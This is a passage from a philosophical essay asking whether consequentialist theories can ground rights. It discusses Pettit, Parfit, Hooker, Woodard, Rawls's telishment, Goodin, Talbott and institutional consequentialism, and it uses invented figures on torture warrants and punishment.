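If the archangel lived next door, he would read your diary when, and only when, that would do the most good. He would never read it out of curiosity or misjudge what he would find. If the only objection to calculation is that people make mistakes, he would be an ideal neighbour. But your diary would stay private only as long as he saw no advantage in reading it, so you might reasonably stop writing down anything that could ever be useful to someone else.

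Your diary is not secure even if the archangel includes your loss of privacy in each calculation. Reading it once and telling nobody may harm you very little, so it can easily be worthwhile. Even in years when he never touches the diary, it is insecure because he would read it if the benefits outweighed the harm. He can give you a private diary only by being someone who does not consider reading it. Since he never makes mistakes, he can work this out and try to become such a person.

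Whether he should stop calculating depends on how much good he would give up. Suppose being able to rely on him is worth 10 units of well-being a year to you, and an occasion to do good by reading the diary arises every twenty years. If each occasion is worth 100 units, calculating gains only 5 units a year, so he should stop. If each is worth 500 units, it gains 25 a year, so he should continue. Pettit's argument therefore supports some rights much more strongly than others. It works well for privacy and free speech, since people need to rely on them constantly and violating them rarely brings great benefits. It is less clear that the argument rules out an archangel surgeon who calculates. His patients would lose the assurance that their doctor was on their side, but fewer of them would die.

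Because people are fallible, the two arguments support each other in practice. People worry that a neighbour who calculates will miscalculate, and also that he thinks their privacy is his to weigh up. In experiments, people often place more trust in someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for others, though these results do not show which worry matters more. The two arguments differ in what they imply if people's judgement improves. The argument from error implies that a better judge needs weaker commitments and a perfect judge needs none, whereas on Pettit's argument the commitments remain valuable however good the judge becomes.

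Pettit's argument also gives the right-holder a more central place than the argument from error does. Critics of utilitarianism, as Frey describes them, object that it explains why killing is wrong largely through effects on people other than the victim, when the explanation should be more closely tied to the victim. The argument from error protects the young man because surgeons are unreliable, whereas Pettit argues that the surgeon should refrain from calculating because this gives the young man himself something valuable. Whether that is enough to give him a right is a further question.

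Pettit's argument assumes that being secure is better for a person than merely believing that she is. If only feeling secure mattered, the archangel could read the diary in secret and pretend to be a neighbour who never would. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves, would have to approve, since an archangel would never get caught. Railton gives a reason to accept Pettit's assumption in discussing Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give someone any experiences she liked while cutting her off from the real world. Most people would not want to live in it, which suggests that they care about how things actually are as well as how they seem. Railton's own list of things that are good in themselves includes autonomy, solidarity and respect as well as happiness. A consequentialist with a list like that can say that the woman whose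 neighbour secretly reads her diary has lost something, even if she never finds out.

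## Whether a useful commitment amounts to a right

A right has to do more than keep its holder safe. The young man is safe with a surgeon who accepts the argument from error and never thinks of taking organs from a healthy patient. But a shopkeeper is also safe from a burglar who has lost his nerve, and that does not give the shopkeeper a right.

Woodard (2019), in *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, lists three features that reasons connected with rights usually have. They are relative to the agent. For example, someone who has made a deal has a reason to keep it that nobody else has. They can act as constraints, so that breaching a right is sometimes wrong even when it would do more good. And they are usually decisive, in that they outweigh opposing reasons and good people treat them as settling what to do.

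The surgeon's commitment accounts for only part of this. He treats the young man's refusal as decisive when he deliberates. But if act-consequentialism is true, he has the same reason for action as everyone else, which is to bring about the best outcome, even when that means killing the young man.

### Rights or good habits?

Critics therefore say that the young man has no right against the surgeon, and that people only treat him *as if* he had one because of the surgeon's habits. Woodard makes the same point about torture. If torturing someone would do the most good, an act-utilitarian can recommend a strict disposition not to torture, but cannot explain why torturing that person would be wrong.

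The habits may also differ between people. Hooker notes that act-consequentialists should recommend to each person whatever way of deciding works best for them. A surgeon with unusually good judgement might do best with a weaker commitment. The young man's protection would then depend on which surgeon he met, whereas we usually think that a right binds everyone equally.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests a reply. Parfit imagines Clare, a consequentialist who can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She benefits her child because she loves him, though she believes this is wrong because it makes the outcome worse. But she does not think she deserves blame. The best motives a parent can have include a strong love for her children, which will sometimes lead her to choose the worse outcome. It would be wrong for Clare to get rid of this love,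 so she has no reason to feel remorse when she acts on it. Parfit calls this "blameless wrongdoing".

Clare could have helped the stranger, since nobody forced her not to. She can reply that she would have helped only if her motives had been different, and that those motives would have made things worse overall. It might be better still if parents stopped loving their children so strongly whenever strangers needed help more, but Parfit thinks human love cannot be controlled that precisely.

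He then supposes that Clare refrains from killing him although she correctly believes that his death would make the outcome better. She refrains because she has a strong disposition not to kill, which it would be wrong for her to lose. The sheriff could be in the same position. *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* mentions a judicial official who has the best possible character in consequentialist terms and therefore cannot knowingly cause an innocent person's death, even in the rare case where this would be best.

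Most people will deny that Clare does anything wrong by not killing Parfit, but they agree with her that she deserves no blame. Parfit suggests that perhaps we should not object to calling her restraint "wrong" if the word does not have its usual implications.

The surgeon who does kill, in one of the rare cases where killing is best, is in the opposite position to Clare. His act is right by the act-consequentialist criterion. But act-consequentialists usually hold that we should blame people when blaming them does good, and blaming this surgeon would discourage others who are more likely to be mistaken. On this view, he should be blamed even though he did the right thing. In practice, then, people would react to the two surgeons just as they would if the young man had a right.

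Hooker finds this combination of views extremely counterintuitive. If blame depends only on its effects, someone could be blamed for doing as he should. Suppose the surgeon refuses to kill, the five patients die, and their families will attack the hospital unless its board publicly condemns him. If condemning him would do the most good, the board should blame him for following the policy that act-consequentialists recommend. The case resembles the sheriff's, except that the innocent person is blamed rather than hanged.

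The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes a more reasonable position, on which people deserve blame for doing what the recommended way of deciding rules out. An act-consequentialist can accept this for the same reasons she recommends firm commitments, since boards that calculate when to blame will also make mistakes and favour themselves. The surgeon would then always deserve blame for killing and never for refusing to kill.

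After this repair, the verdict that the killing was right no longer affects how anyone should decide, whom they should blame or what they should regret. But it still affects how we explain the blame. The act-consequentialist says the surgeon deserves blame because he was willing to do something that usually turns out badly, while the young man's family would say the surgeon deserves it because of what he did to the young man.

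An act-consequentialist might try to avoid this result by arguing that an act must be right if it comes from a disposition that a person ought to have and ought not to lose, but Parfit gives a counterexample. An enemy will murder a man's children unless the man lets himself be filmed acting obscenely, so he ought to allow it. The enemy can later threaten to wreck the man's career with the film, and the man knows that he will then help commit minor crimes to save it. If he removes the temptation by giving up his career, the enemy will kill the children. He therefore ought to become, and remain, disposed to help with the crimes. But he still acts wrongly each time he helps, because he is protecting only his career. Likewise, the fact that surgeons ought to be disposed to refuse does not make every refusal right.

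### To whom does the surgeon owe his restraint?

If the young man has a right, the surgeon owes restraint to him in particular. Woodard illustrates this with a man whom the state detains without a fair trial, in a country where the law gives nobody a right to one. If we say only that the law ought to change, we leave open whether his detention is wrong as things stand. Even if we add that it is wrong, we omit that the wrong was in some sense "directed" at him.

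Many useful rules create duties that are owed to no one in particular. If a town forbids people to water their gardens during a drought, a man who waters his roses does wrong, but no neighbour can give him permission and he owes no particular neighbour an apology. If the rule against killing patients were like this, the surgeon would have done wrong by breaking a useful rule, but he would not have wronged the young man.

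Frey describes an extreme version of the problem. If killing someone is wrong because it reduces the total pleasure in the world, the killer could make up the loss by creating a new person whose life will be about as pleasant. But nobody thinks that creating a new person makes amends to the victim.

A consequentialist can reply that the most useful rules often do create duties owed to particular people. The best rule about private letters would let the woman who owns them give permission to read them, because she knows what they contain and how she would be harmed if someone read them. Woodard points out that when people have authority over their own affairs, they can find out what is good for them by trying things and changing their minds, and others know whose agreement they need. The best rule would also require someone who read the letters without permission to apologise to her, because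 she is the one who can no longer rely on him. The drought rule is different because it would be useless if each household could exempt its neighbours.

If a duty protects the woman, she can waive it, and its breach entitles her to an apology, then it has most of what we mean by a duty to her. Some rights lack one of these elements. A small child cannot waive his right not to be abused, but the right still protects his interests, and anyone who abuses him owes him amends.

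Critics could answer that a rule can require apologies to things that cannot be wronged. A rule that soldiers apologise to the flag when they drop it might be useful, but the flag has no right against them. The rule about letters differs because it protects one of the woman's interests, and on Pettit's argument it gives her a benefit she could not get if her neighbour decided each case on its merits. This defence is therefore most convincing where a right mainly benefits its holder, as a right against torture does. It is less convincing for a journalist's right to protect his sources, if Raz is correct that this right rests mostly on the public's interest.

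Act-consequentialists can use this reply only to explain how people should *think* about their duties. By their criterion, the surgeon owes the young man nothing that he does not also owe the five. He owes the young man something in particular only if the rule helps determine which acts are wrong.

### Can one person believe both things?

The gap between the rules people follow and the standard that justifies them may also create a conflict in one person's thinking. Bernard Williams doubted that someone could value a rule for its own sake and also regard it as a tool. A guard is supposed to think that a prisoner's right settles the matter while he is dealing with her, but that the right is a device for promoting well-being when he reflects at home.

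Tanyi and Miklos present this as a choice between two unattractive options. If everyone knows that the rules merely summarise what usually works, anyone may revise them at any time, and people can no longer rely on them. If people are instead to value the rules for their own sake because they do not know their purpose, someone has to keep the true theory secret.

Hare thinks people can know the purpose of rights without taking them less seriously. In his reply to J. L. Mackie in Frey's volume, he insists that rights lose none of their "sanctity" when we assign them to everyday thinking. He thinks we should be extremely reluctant to override them and should feel bad even when we are justified in doing so. He also thinks parents cannot teach children to follow moral principles consistently without giving them a strong aversion to breaking them. An adult can learn why her parents did this and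 still have the aversion. Similarly, Clare knows that the world is better when parents love their children, but knowing this does not make her love her own child any less.

Tanyi and Miklos suggest that people can keep the two outlooks separate, as judges set aside their personal views in court. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because judges do not usually use their public role to assess their private opinions. They also rely on Jonas Olson's discussion of how people could keep their moral beliefs if they became convinced that all such beliefs are false. Olson thinks someone can believe something at a given moment while being disposed to deny it in other contexts. In daily life, habit and emotion would keep the critical view in the background. Since people would take it up only occasionally, Tanyi and Miklos do not expect it to make people's lives unstable.

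This part of the reply is weaker than Hare's. A person who believes at work that torture is wrong whatever the consequences, and denies it in the evening, has inconsistent beliefs even if this never troubles her. She can avoid the inconsistency by being firmly committed to never torturing anyone, for reasons she understands, without believing that the rule has no further justification.

The hardest case is one that looks like a real exception, because both outlooks then apply to the same decision. Even then they usually agree, because a surgeon who reflects critically and allows for his own fallibility has reason to refuse. They conflict only if he somehow *knows* that the exception is real, as Parfit stipulates that Clare does. People rarely know this, so Williams's objection is much less serious in practice than in such examples.

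### Putting the rules into the criterion

Rule-consequentialists avoid the conflict even when the surgeon knows the exception is real. They hold that killing the young man is wrong because the best rules forbid it, even though killing him would save more lives. A surgeon who refuses need not regard his refusal as a useful mistake, and if he kills, people can blame him for acting wrongly.

Hooker defends the best-known recent version of rule-consequentialism. In his *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, whether an act is wrong depends on the code of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Value here means well-being, with some priority for the worst off. Each part of this definition affects which rights people have.

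Internalising a rule means acquiring the motives that go with it as well as obeying it, and those motives have their own effects. If we could teach people to care equally about everyone only by making them care less about their families, they might end up caring weakly about everybody. Hooker thinks this would not be a happy world, even if people always followed the rule.

Hooker considers new generations so that he can count the burden of teaching a code to children without counting the burden of getting adults to give up the code they already have. Suppose a society has taught its members that women should be subservient to men. If the burden of changing their minds counted, past injustice would weaken the case for women's equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the theory should endorse the same code for Michigan and Mississippi in the 1960s, although racist attitudes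 would have been harder to replace in Mississippi.

He considers expected value because people cannot know which rules would actually turn out best, and it would be ridiculous to blame them for not following those rules. He assumes a few people will reject the code, because otherwise it would need no rules about punishment.

### Does the best code collapse into a single rule?

Critics have argued that rule-consequentialists must agree with act-consequentialists about every case. One version of the argument is that the best code would contain only the rule "maximise the good". Hooker replies that people who had internalised this rule would calculate all the time, with the familiar bad effects.

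In the other version, critics start with a simple rule such as "do not kill" and add an exception for every case where breaking it does more good than following it. One exception might be "unless you can save five patients and nobody will find out". With all its exceptions, the rule would permit exactly the killings that act-consequentialists permit.

Hooker answers that people would trust one another less if everyone were ready to make the exceptions, and that children would find the rules harder to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with invented numbers. Once people have accepted a simple code, it is worth *n*, while a more complicated code would be worth *n* + 5. But the burden of getting people to accept the code is 1 for the simple code and 7 for the complicated one. The simple code is better overall, because *n* − 1 is more than *n* − 2. The best code will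 therefore leave out exceptions that do too little good to be worth teaching.

This makes the young man's right depend partly on how easily people learn. If learning complicated rules took no time or effort, that reason for excluding exceptions would disappear. Hooker's definition leaves out any generation living after a development that makes complicated codes much easier to internalise. But it is hard for a consequentialist to explain why such a generation should not have a more complicated code. Its members would still need to trust their surgeons, so the young man would not lose all protection.

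### Rule-worship

If we choose rules because they do good, it seems odd to follow one when we know that breaking it would do more good. Critics call this rule-worship, and David Lyons raised a related problem about legal rights. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* cites Wiland's complaint that it is "rather arbitrary" to use the good to justify the rules but not to judge single acts.

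Some rule-consequentialists reply that a society whose members accepted their theory would be better off than a society of act-consequentialists. Hooker thinks this would show only that the theory is useful to believe, and a useful belief can be false.

His own reply is that a rule-consequentialist need not ultimately aim to maximise the good. He describes Sue, whose basic moral motive is to act in ways she can defend impartially. She thinks that following impartially justified rules is defensible in this way, and that rule-consequentialism is the best account of which rules those are. She has no deeper commitment to producing the best outcome, so she does not contradict herself when she follows a rule that produces a worse one.

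Sue still needs a reason to accept rule-consequentialism. Hooker argues that it fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals and explains them by a single impartial principle. Most of us are confident, for example, that a murder can be wrong even if it does slightly more good than harm. Hooker prefers the impartial explanation of this conviction to a theory that simply assumes that a murder I commit is worse, from my point of view, than one someone else commits.

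This answers the charge of incoherence, but it limits what the theory can achieve. Hooker uses our conviction that the surgeon may not kill as evidence for rule-consequentialism, and then uses rule-consequentialism to explain the prohibition. This is not circular, since scientists also support a theory with the observations it explains. But someone who starts with no convictions about rights, and cares only about outcomes, has no reason to accept the theory. A status theorist can also claim to explain these convictions, and so can cite the same evidence for a rival theory.

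Hooker reports a different defence from Susan Wolf. She holds that morality is a practice with its own rules and roles, and that we can think its point is to bring about the greatest good without thinking that this is the point of our own lives. Hooker agrees, but thinks we would need an argument for seeing morality this way, and he expects that argument to rely on our convictions too.

### Preventing disasters

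A code with no exceptions would sometimes lead to catastrophe, so Hooker includes a rule that people should break the other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. If you can reach a nuclear power station in time to stop an accident only by taking my car without permission, you should take it, but you may not take it merely because you would get slightly more use out of it than I would.

It is hard to say what counts as a disaster. Hooker counts a single death as one when he discusses breaking a promise. If one death is a disaster, so are five, and the surgeon could apparently kill the young man to prevent them. To avoid this, the clause has to require a greater disaster for a more serious breach, so that preventing one death may justify breaking a promise but preventing five does not justify murder. We then have to say how many deaths would justify it, a problem that moderates about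 rights also face.

*Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* asks whether the clause is vague and whether that matters. Some vagueness may be an advantage, because an exact list of disasters would be hard to teach. Unlike moderates, rule-consequentialists can also set a rough threshold by asking what would happen if people had internalised a looser or stricter clause. The answer depends largely on how often people would wrongly believe a disaster was coming, as did the comparison between a simple ban on torture and a qualified one.

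### Doing one's part

Another problem with judging rules by what would happen if nearly everyone internalised them is that many people may not. Suppose the best code requires burdensome restraint to protect the environment, but hardly anyone else is following it. Following the code would then be a large sacrifice that achieves nothing. Hooker reports that Parfit's solution was to add a rule against making sacrifices that do no good at all.

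Woodard, also a utilitarian, starts instead from what people already do. He distinguishes two kinds of reason. An act-based reason comes from the good an act would do, while a pattern-based reason comes from the act being one's part in a good pattern of action. One has a pattern-based reason only if the pattern has a sufficient chance of being realised if one does one's part.

In one such pattern, people do not torture one another, and they treat the fact that an act would be torture as usually enough to rule it out. This makes everyone more secure, so each person has a strong reason to do their part by not torturing. According to Woodard, a moral right not to be tortured consists of reasons of this kind. His account explains rights by a pattern of respect for rights, but it is not circular, because he can describe the pattern, as here, without mentioning rights.

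These reasons have the three features Woodard looks for in a right. They are relative to the agent, because nobody else can do my part. They act as constraints, because the reason to do my part does not depend on whether torture would do more good on this occasion. They are usually decisive, because the pattern is so valuable. They can still be outweighed, so he can say it is sometimes right to infringe a right.

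A pattern in which people avoid torture except when it would do the most good might seem even better. Woodard replies that much of the benefit comes from people's strong motivation not to torture. That motivation is valuable partly because it controls what they do, so we cannot keep it and simply add the beneficial exceptions.

It is less clear why doing one's part should outweigh doing more good. If an official could do slightly more good by torturing one prisoner, the pattern would probably survive that one act. Woodard does not try to show that the torture would have hidden bad effects. He argues that the idea of doing one's part explains constraints better than act-consequentialists can, because it concerns the agent's own act from the start. Critics of rule-worship could object to this too. But the idea is familiar, since many people think they should help with a shared task even when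 the others could manage without them. Woodard admits that he has no full theory of which patterns give people reasons.

### Which version comes closest to a right?

Hooker's and Woodard's accounts come closer to grounding a right than one that relies only on useful commitments. On both, a surgeon who kills one patient to save five acts wrongly, and the rule or pattern that makes the killing wrong can include that patient's power to refuse and his claim to redress. Both also do better than an account that counts rights violations as bad outcomes, because under them a surgeon may not commit one murder merely to prevent two others.

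Woodard's and Hooker's accounts differ most where few people respect the right. Woodard argues that a prisoner has a right not to be tortured even in a country where torture is legal, because an official who refrains joins the many people there and abroad who already refrain. But if nobody anywhere respected a right, there would be no pattern for anyone to join, and Woodard accepts that moral rights have not always existed. A slave in a world where nobody had yet objected to slavery would apparently have no right to be free. On Hooker's account she would have that right, because the best code would forbid slavery whether or not anyone had thought of it.

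Hooker's version therefore comes closest to a moral right, since moral rights are not supposed to depend on custom. Woodard's version has the advantage that people have good reason to think their restraint contributes to something that exists, whereas Hooker's code may not exist in any society. This advantage matters less for rights like the right against torture, because refraining from torture protects the prisoner even if nobody else refrains.

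## Why the case is different for institutions

Hooker's ideal code may not exist in any society, but people do adopt constitutions and statutes, and an act-consequentialist can evaluate that choice. A rule against killing patients is only one of the things the surgeon may take into account when he decides whether to kill the young man, whereas members of a parliament deciding whether surgeons may take organs by force are choosing between rules. A vote for a law is a single act, but its main consequences are those of having the law, so an act-consequentialist and a rule-consequentialist will give a legislator much the same advice.

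The charge of rule-worship does not arise here either, because a legislator is deciding which rule to have, not following one even though breaking it would do more good. It does arise for the judge or police officer who later has to apply the law.

### Punishing the innocent as a public policy

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, used this difference to defend utilitarianism, which he later, in 1971, accused of ignoring the distinction between persons. In his example, a boy asks his father why J is in jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father says it lets everyone sleep in peace. A judge looks back at what J did, while a legislator looks ahead to what a system of punishment will do for society. A utilitarian can therefore hold that judges should punish only the guilty, because a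 system in which they do so serves society best.

The philosopher E. F. Carritt had raised an objection much like the sheriff's case, in which officials hang an innocent man to deter a cruel crime whose perpetrators they cannot catch. Rawls asked who would have the authority to do this. The rules of some office would have to grant that power, and a utilitarian should ask whether it would be good to have such an office. In the resulting institution, which Rawls called "telishment", senior judges may respond to a wave of crimes by arranging for a court to convict an innocent man of a similar crime whenever they think this is best for society. They must first consult the chief of police, the justice minister and a committee of the legislature.

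Rawls thought the dangers of telishment are obvious once we picture it in practice. It depends on deceiving the public, so it is hard to see who could check that officials were staying within their powers. People would not know whether a convict was a criminal or a victim of the scheme, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether the same would happen to them. Rawls compared punishment to a price system, which would have little point if people learned the price of something only after agreeing to buy it.

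Goodin (1995), in *Government house utilitarianism*, adds that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence. Suppose that a thief has a 50 per cent chance of a two-year sentence, or twelve months in prison on average. If honest people never go to prison, he can avoid all twelve months by not stealing. If officials give the same sentence to one honest person in ten, honest people serve 2.4 months on average, so he avoids only 9.6 months by not stealing.

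These arguments do not prove that telishment could never be useful. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of whether utilitarian considerations would "definitely" lead us to reject it, and Rawls claimed only that a utilitarian justification was most unlikely. But a critic who thinks that utilitarians must accept telishment now has to describe a whole institution, with its officials, its safeguards and its effects over many years, which is much harder than describing one useful hanging.

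On Rawls's argument, institutional rules also protect people in a way that a sheriff's good character does not. If no office includes the power to convict someone known to be innocent, each citizen has a legal immunity, whoever the sheriff is. Bentham had noticed that a law requiring judges to hang thieves needs a second law to protect the innocent, one that forbids judges to hang anyone a court has not convicted.

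### Why officials may not reopen the question

Rawls thought that people overlook this defence of utilitarianism because they regard rules as summaries of past decisions. On this view, the rule against breaking promises just means that breaking them has usually turned out badly, and anyone may set the rule aside when a case seems different. Rawls argued instead that some rules define a practice, with its own roles and moves. In baseball, a batter who has had three strikes cannot ask for a fourth on the grounds that it would make the game more exciting, although the league could consider this reason when it revises the rules.

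Promising is also a practice, in which people give up the freedom to do whatever turns out to be best so that others can make plans. Someone who defended breaking a promise only by saying that it was best on the whole would not seem to understand what a promise is. The practice does allow some excuses, for example that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences.

Some human rights law has a similar structure. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets governments suspend certain rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it lists others, including the right not to be tortured, that they may never suspend. A minister who wants to suspend a right has to show that a permitted exception applies, not just that suspending it would be best on the whole.

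Rawls's account is more helpful for some rights than for others. Nobody can vote or have a fair trial without rules that define elections and courts, so a judge who ignores the rules because a conviction would be useful is not holding a fair trial. But torture does not depend on any rules. A police officer who tortures a suspect exceeds the powers of his office, but he is still torturing someone. We still need to ask whether the law should permit torture, and the answer depends on the effects of such a law.

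### What lawmakers know

Philosophers usually classify forms of utilitarianism by whether people use the utilitarian standard to choose acts, rules or motives. Goodin thinks it also matters who uses it. An individual often knows a good deal about her own circumstances, whereas lawmakers mostly know averages. They can be confident that compulsory seat belts will prevent many more deaths than they cause, but they cannot identify the few people who would survive a crash only by being thrown clear of the car. Laws can also make people behave in a certain way more often, but they cannot fit every case. Lawmakers who want to maximise well-being therefore have little choice but to use general rules.

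Goodin argues that general rules are also desirable. If officials could treat anyone as an exception, people wouldn't know what the law might require of them next year and would find it harder to make long-term commitments. Simple rules cost the state less to enforce because people can apply them to themselves. Goodin concludes that utilitarian lawmakers would adopt virtually the same rules as people who believe in strict moral duties.

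This conclusion is too optimistic. Laws that require everyone to attend the state church, or that forbid women to own property, are general, simple and predictable. Arguments about predictability give good reasons to reject secret arrests and arbitrary convictions, but not laws that oppress people openly and consistently. To reject those laws, a consequentialist needs to show how they affect people's lives.

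### Talbott's list of rights

William Talbott attempted this in *Human Rights and Human Well-being* (2010), which defends a list of rights all governments should assure. According to Colleen Murphy's review, he evaluates changes to a society's moral and legal practices by what he calls the main principle. Roughly, a change is an improvement if the whole system of practices would then equitably promote the life prospects of everyone who takes part better than it does now, and better than any relevant alternative would. The change must also not reduce the life prospects of bystanders. The principle does not protect the prospects of people who irresponsibly refuse to comply.

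Talbott then uses the principle to argue for several groups of rights:

- **Security rights** protect people from harm to their bodies and property. Talbott thinks that they have to include a right to the government's protection as well as a right that others not attack us, because a government that leaves people exposed to basic harms cannot equitably promote their life prospects.
- **Autonomy rights**, such as freedom of expression, help people to find out what is good for them. Normal adults are usually better judges of their own good than other people are, but only if they can hear criticism and learn from different ways of living.
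- **Economic rights**, such as property and contract rights, give people a reason to spend their time on improvements that will pay off later.
- **Democratic rights**, together with autonomy rights, help a government to learn how well its policies are working and how it should respond.
- **Rights to opportunity and social insurance** are necessary for promoting life prospects equitably.

This list gives consequentialists a better answer to the state church. A government that bans other forms of worship prevents people from discovering which way of life suits them, and if it also bans criticism, it will not learn how much harm the policy does.

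Talbott's principle protects minorities partly because it is not utilitarian. A law that made nine tenths of the population richer by ruining the rest might increase total well-being, but it would not promote everyone's prospects equitably. The condition about bystanders is harder for a consequentialist to accept. It seems to rule out a reform that would greatly benefit millions if it made a few outsiders slightly worse off. A consequentialist might adopt the condition as a rule of thumb, because governments tend to underestimate the harm they do to outsiders, but she could not treat it as a basic principle without giving up consequentialism.

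Murphy finds Talbott's case for robust rights compelling, but objects that the strength of these rights still depends on empirical facts. She thinks he does not explain why rights should have a principled basis that would remain if the facts were different. A consequentialist can reply that facts about how governments behave over decades are much more stable than facts about a single act. For example, censoring a particular newspaper today may be useful, but maintaining a censor for decades is far less likely to be. This reply reduces Murphy's worry but does not remove it, because even stable facts could have been different.

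### Who has to feed the hungry?

A person has a claim-right only if somebody owes her a duty. This is a problem for rights to food and health care. If a hungry woman lives in a city where thousands of people could afford to feed her, it is hard to say which of them wrongs her by not doing so. For this reason, Mill thought that nobody has a right to charity.

Bailey (1997), in *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, describes a similar problem for utilitarians. They have a general duty to make things go as well as possible, but the result of each person's actions depends on what many others do. Someone who doesn't know how the others are likely to act cannot get useful guidance from utility alone.

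Suppose ten people in a town cannot feed themselves, and feeding each costs £5,000 a year. If twenty generous residents share the cost, each pays £2,500, and if they do not coordinate, they may all help the same person. If the town taxes its 1,000 earners, each pays £50. The town can also set up an office with a duty to feed anyone who qualifies. If the office turns away a hungry woman, she knows who has wronged her and where to appeal.

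*Institutional Consequentialism and Global Governance*, by Miklós and Tanyi, gives vaccination as a further example. Once enough people are immune to a disease, one more vaccination makes no real difference, but if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would be immune. The consequentialist standard does not determine which individuals should get vaccinated, so institutions have to assign the duty, and their choice will be partly arbitrary. Legislators may also face several combinations of property rules, welfare provision and health systems that would have equally good results, and people need them to settle on one. Miklós (2011), in *The Basic Structure and the Principles of Justice*, similarly argues that without existing institutions, principles of justice may not be able to guide individuals.

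The hungry woman may have had a right to food before the town set up its office. On Sumner's account, she had a moral right to it if a policy of giving her a legal right was justified. A consequentialist can add that the residents ought to have set up the office together. Setting it up determines who must feed her, but the reason to feed her is that she is hungry, and she was hungry before the office existed.

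In *Morality within the Limits of Reason* (1988), Russell Hardin bases his utilitarianism on these limits on knowledge and coordination. He stresses that people often lack information about the effects of their choices, and that those effects depend on what others do. This helps to explain why people cannot waive some of their rights. Suppose the law limits the working day to eight hours. One worker might gain by agreeing to work ten, because an employer would prefer to hire him. But if every worker could agree to this, employers could demand ten hours from all of them, and nobody would gain an advantage. The right protects workers as a group only if no individual can give it up. On Hardin's approach, we can also justify taking resources from the rich to give the poor a right to food, housing and medical care only if we can tell that the poor gain more than the rich lose.

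Goodin points out that people expect different things from a parent and from a government. A father who makes sure his child eats well by giving her up for adoption has not done his duty as a parent. But if the Dutch government persuaded the Americans to pay for its flood defences, it would have done its duty to protect Dutch people from floods. Officials are mostly responsible for making sure something happens, whoever does it, and a consequentialist can easily explain such responsibilities.

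This explains rights to food and health care well, and a theory of side constraints like Nozick's could not accommodate those rights. It does not explain the right against torture, because a government that only had to keep torture to a minimum could still torture one suspect to protect others, as in Nozick's utilitarianism of rights. To show that the government itself must not torture, a consequentialist has to return to the effects of giving officials the power to torture.

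### A ban on torture

Suppose that each use of torture reduces well-being by 1 unit, and that a country faces one attack a year that it could avert only by torturing someone. Averting the attack is worth 50 units. The numbers are invented. The legislature can ban torture, let a judge issue warrants for it, or leave the decision to interrogators.

| Rule | Uses a year | Cost of torture | Value of averting the attack | Net result |
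|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete ban** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Judge's warrant** | 10 | 10 | 50 | +40 |
| **Interrogators decide** | 100 | 100 | 50 | −50 |

Letting interrogators decide when to use torture is clearly worse than a ban, even though it averts the attack, because they would use torture a hundred times to get the one useful result. But a ban is worse than a system of warrants in which judges approve ten uses and one of them averts the attack.

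The argument from error compared a simple ban with a qualified one on the assumption that interrogators would apply the exception themselves. A legislature can instead require a judge's approval and pay a lawyer to argue against every request. Miklós and Tanyi cite a similar division of labour in criminal trials, where defence lawyers do what the law allows to get their clients acquitted, even if they know the clients are guilty. The surgeon's colleague was likely to repeat the surgeon's mistakes, but a lawyer whose job is to oppose a request will look for mistakes in it. Institutions can therefore make it safer to allow exceptions to rights, as well as making the rights more secure.

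A consequentialist who supports the ban has to explain what is wrong with the figures for warrants. She could argue that judges would often refuse the one request that mattered. But if there are still ten uses a year, warrants do better than a ban as long as they avert the attack more than 20 per cent of the time. She could also argue that torture is much worse than the example assumes. If each use did more than 5 units of harm, even ten uses would do more harm than the attack.

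A more common argument is that the use of warrants would spread. Officials would request them first for terrorism, then for kidnappings, and then for drug gangs. Warrants do more harm than good once they are used more than 50 times a year. If the number began at 10 and grew by 20 per cent a year, it would pass 50 in the tenth year, and by the sixteenth year the accumulated harm would exceed all the good the warrants had done. A legislature could plan to repeal the system in the ninth year, but by then the country would have trained interrogators, and judges and voters used to the practice.

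Or she could argue that torture does wider harm. Members of the minority that the police suspect most might stop reporting crimes, prisoners might confess to things they had not done, and other governments might copy the system with fewer safeguards. If these harms came to more than 40 units a year, which is an empirical question, the ban would be better even if the number of warrants never rose above ten.

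These arguments give a consequentialist who distrusts governments with such powers good reason to prefer a ban. But if a country could keep warrants to ten a year without any wider harm, the theory would support the warrants, and nine people a year would be tortured for nothing. For someone who thinks the right against torture is absolute, this is enough to refute the theory. A consequentialist can say only that the law should treat the right as absolute because we have no good reason to think any real country meets these conditions.

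### Institutional consequentialism

Miklós and Tanyi build a general theory, institutional consequentialism, on these advantages. It divides moral labour between institutions, which pursue the best outcome, and individuals, who mainly maintain those institutions. Miklós and Tanyi take the idea of such a division from Rawls's later theory of justice, but they justify it by its consequences.

The division of labour lets people act on much less information. A shopkeeper who consults market prices need not work out how her decisions affect everyone else, and a defence lawyer can concentrate on her client. It also lightens the moral demands on individuals. Without institutions, someone who wanted to do the most good might have to decide several times a day how much to give and to whom. A government can deduct a contribution from her salary and send it where it will do the most good.

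Officials have much the same reasons as private citizens not to calculate the best outcome in each decision, so Miklós and Tanyi recommend that both follow general rules with few exceptions. They add that legal rules may even penalise acts that in fact have the best consequences.

Institutional consequentialism still has an act-consequentialist criterion of rightness, unlike rule-consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to George Berkeley. He wrote in 1712 that we should frame rules for the good of mankind but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". Institutional consequentialists can support a constitution that bans torture without exception, but they must accept that an official who broke the ban in the one case where torture worked would have acted rightly.

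### Secrecy and public rules

If the true standard of rightness differs from the rules that people follow, someone has to know about the difference. Henry Sidgwick thought that some acts might be right only if people did them in secret, and that it might be best if most people did not know this. Bernard Williams called this view "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors, because it suggests a small elite governing by a theory it hides from its subjects.

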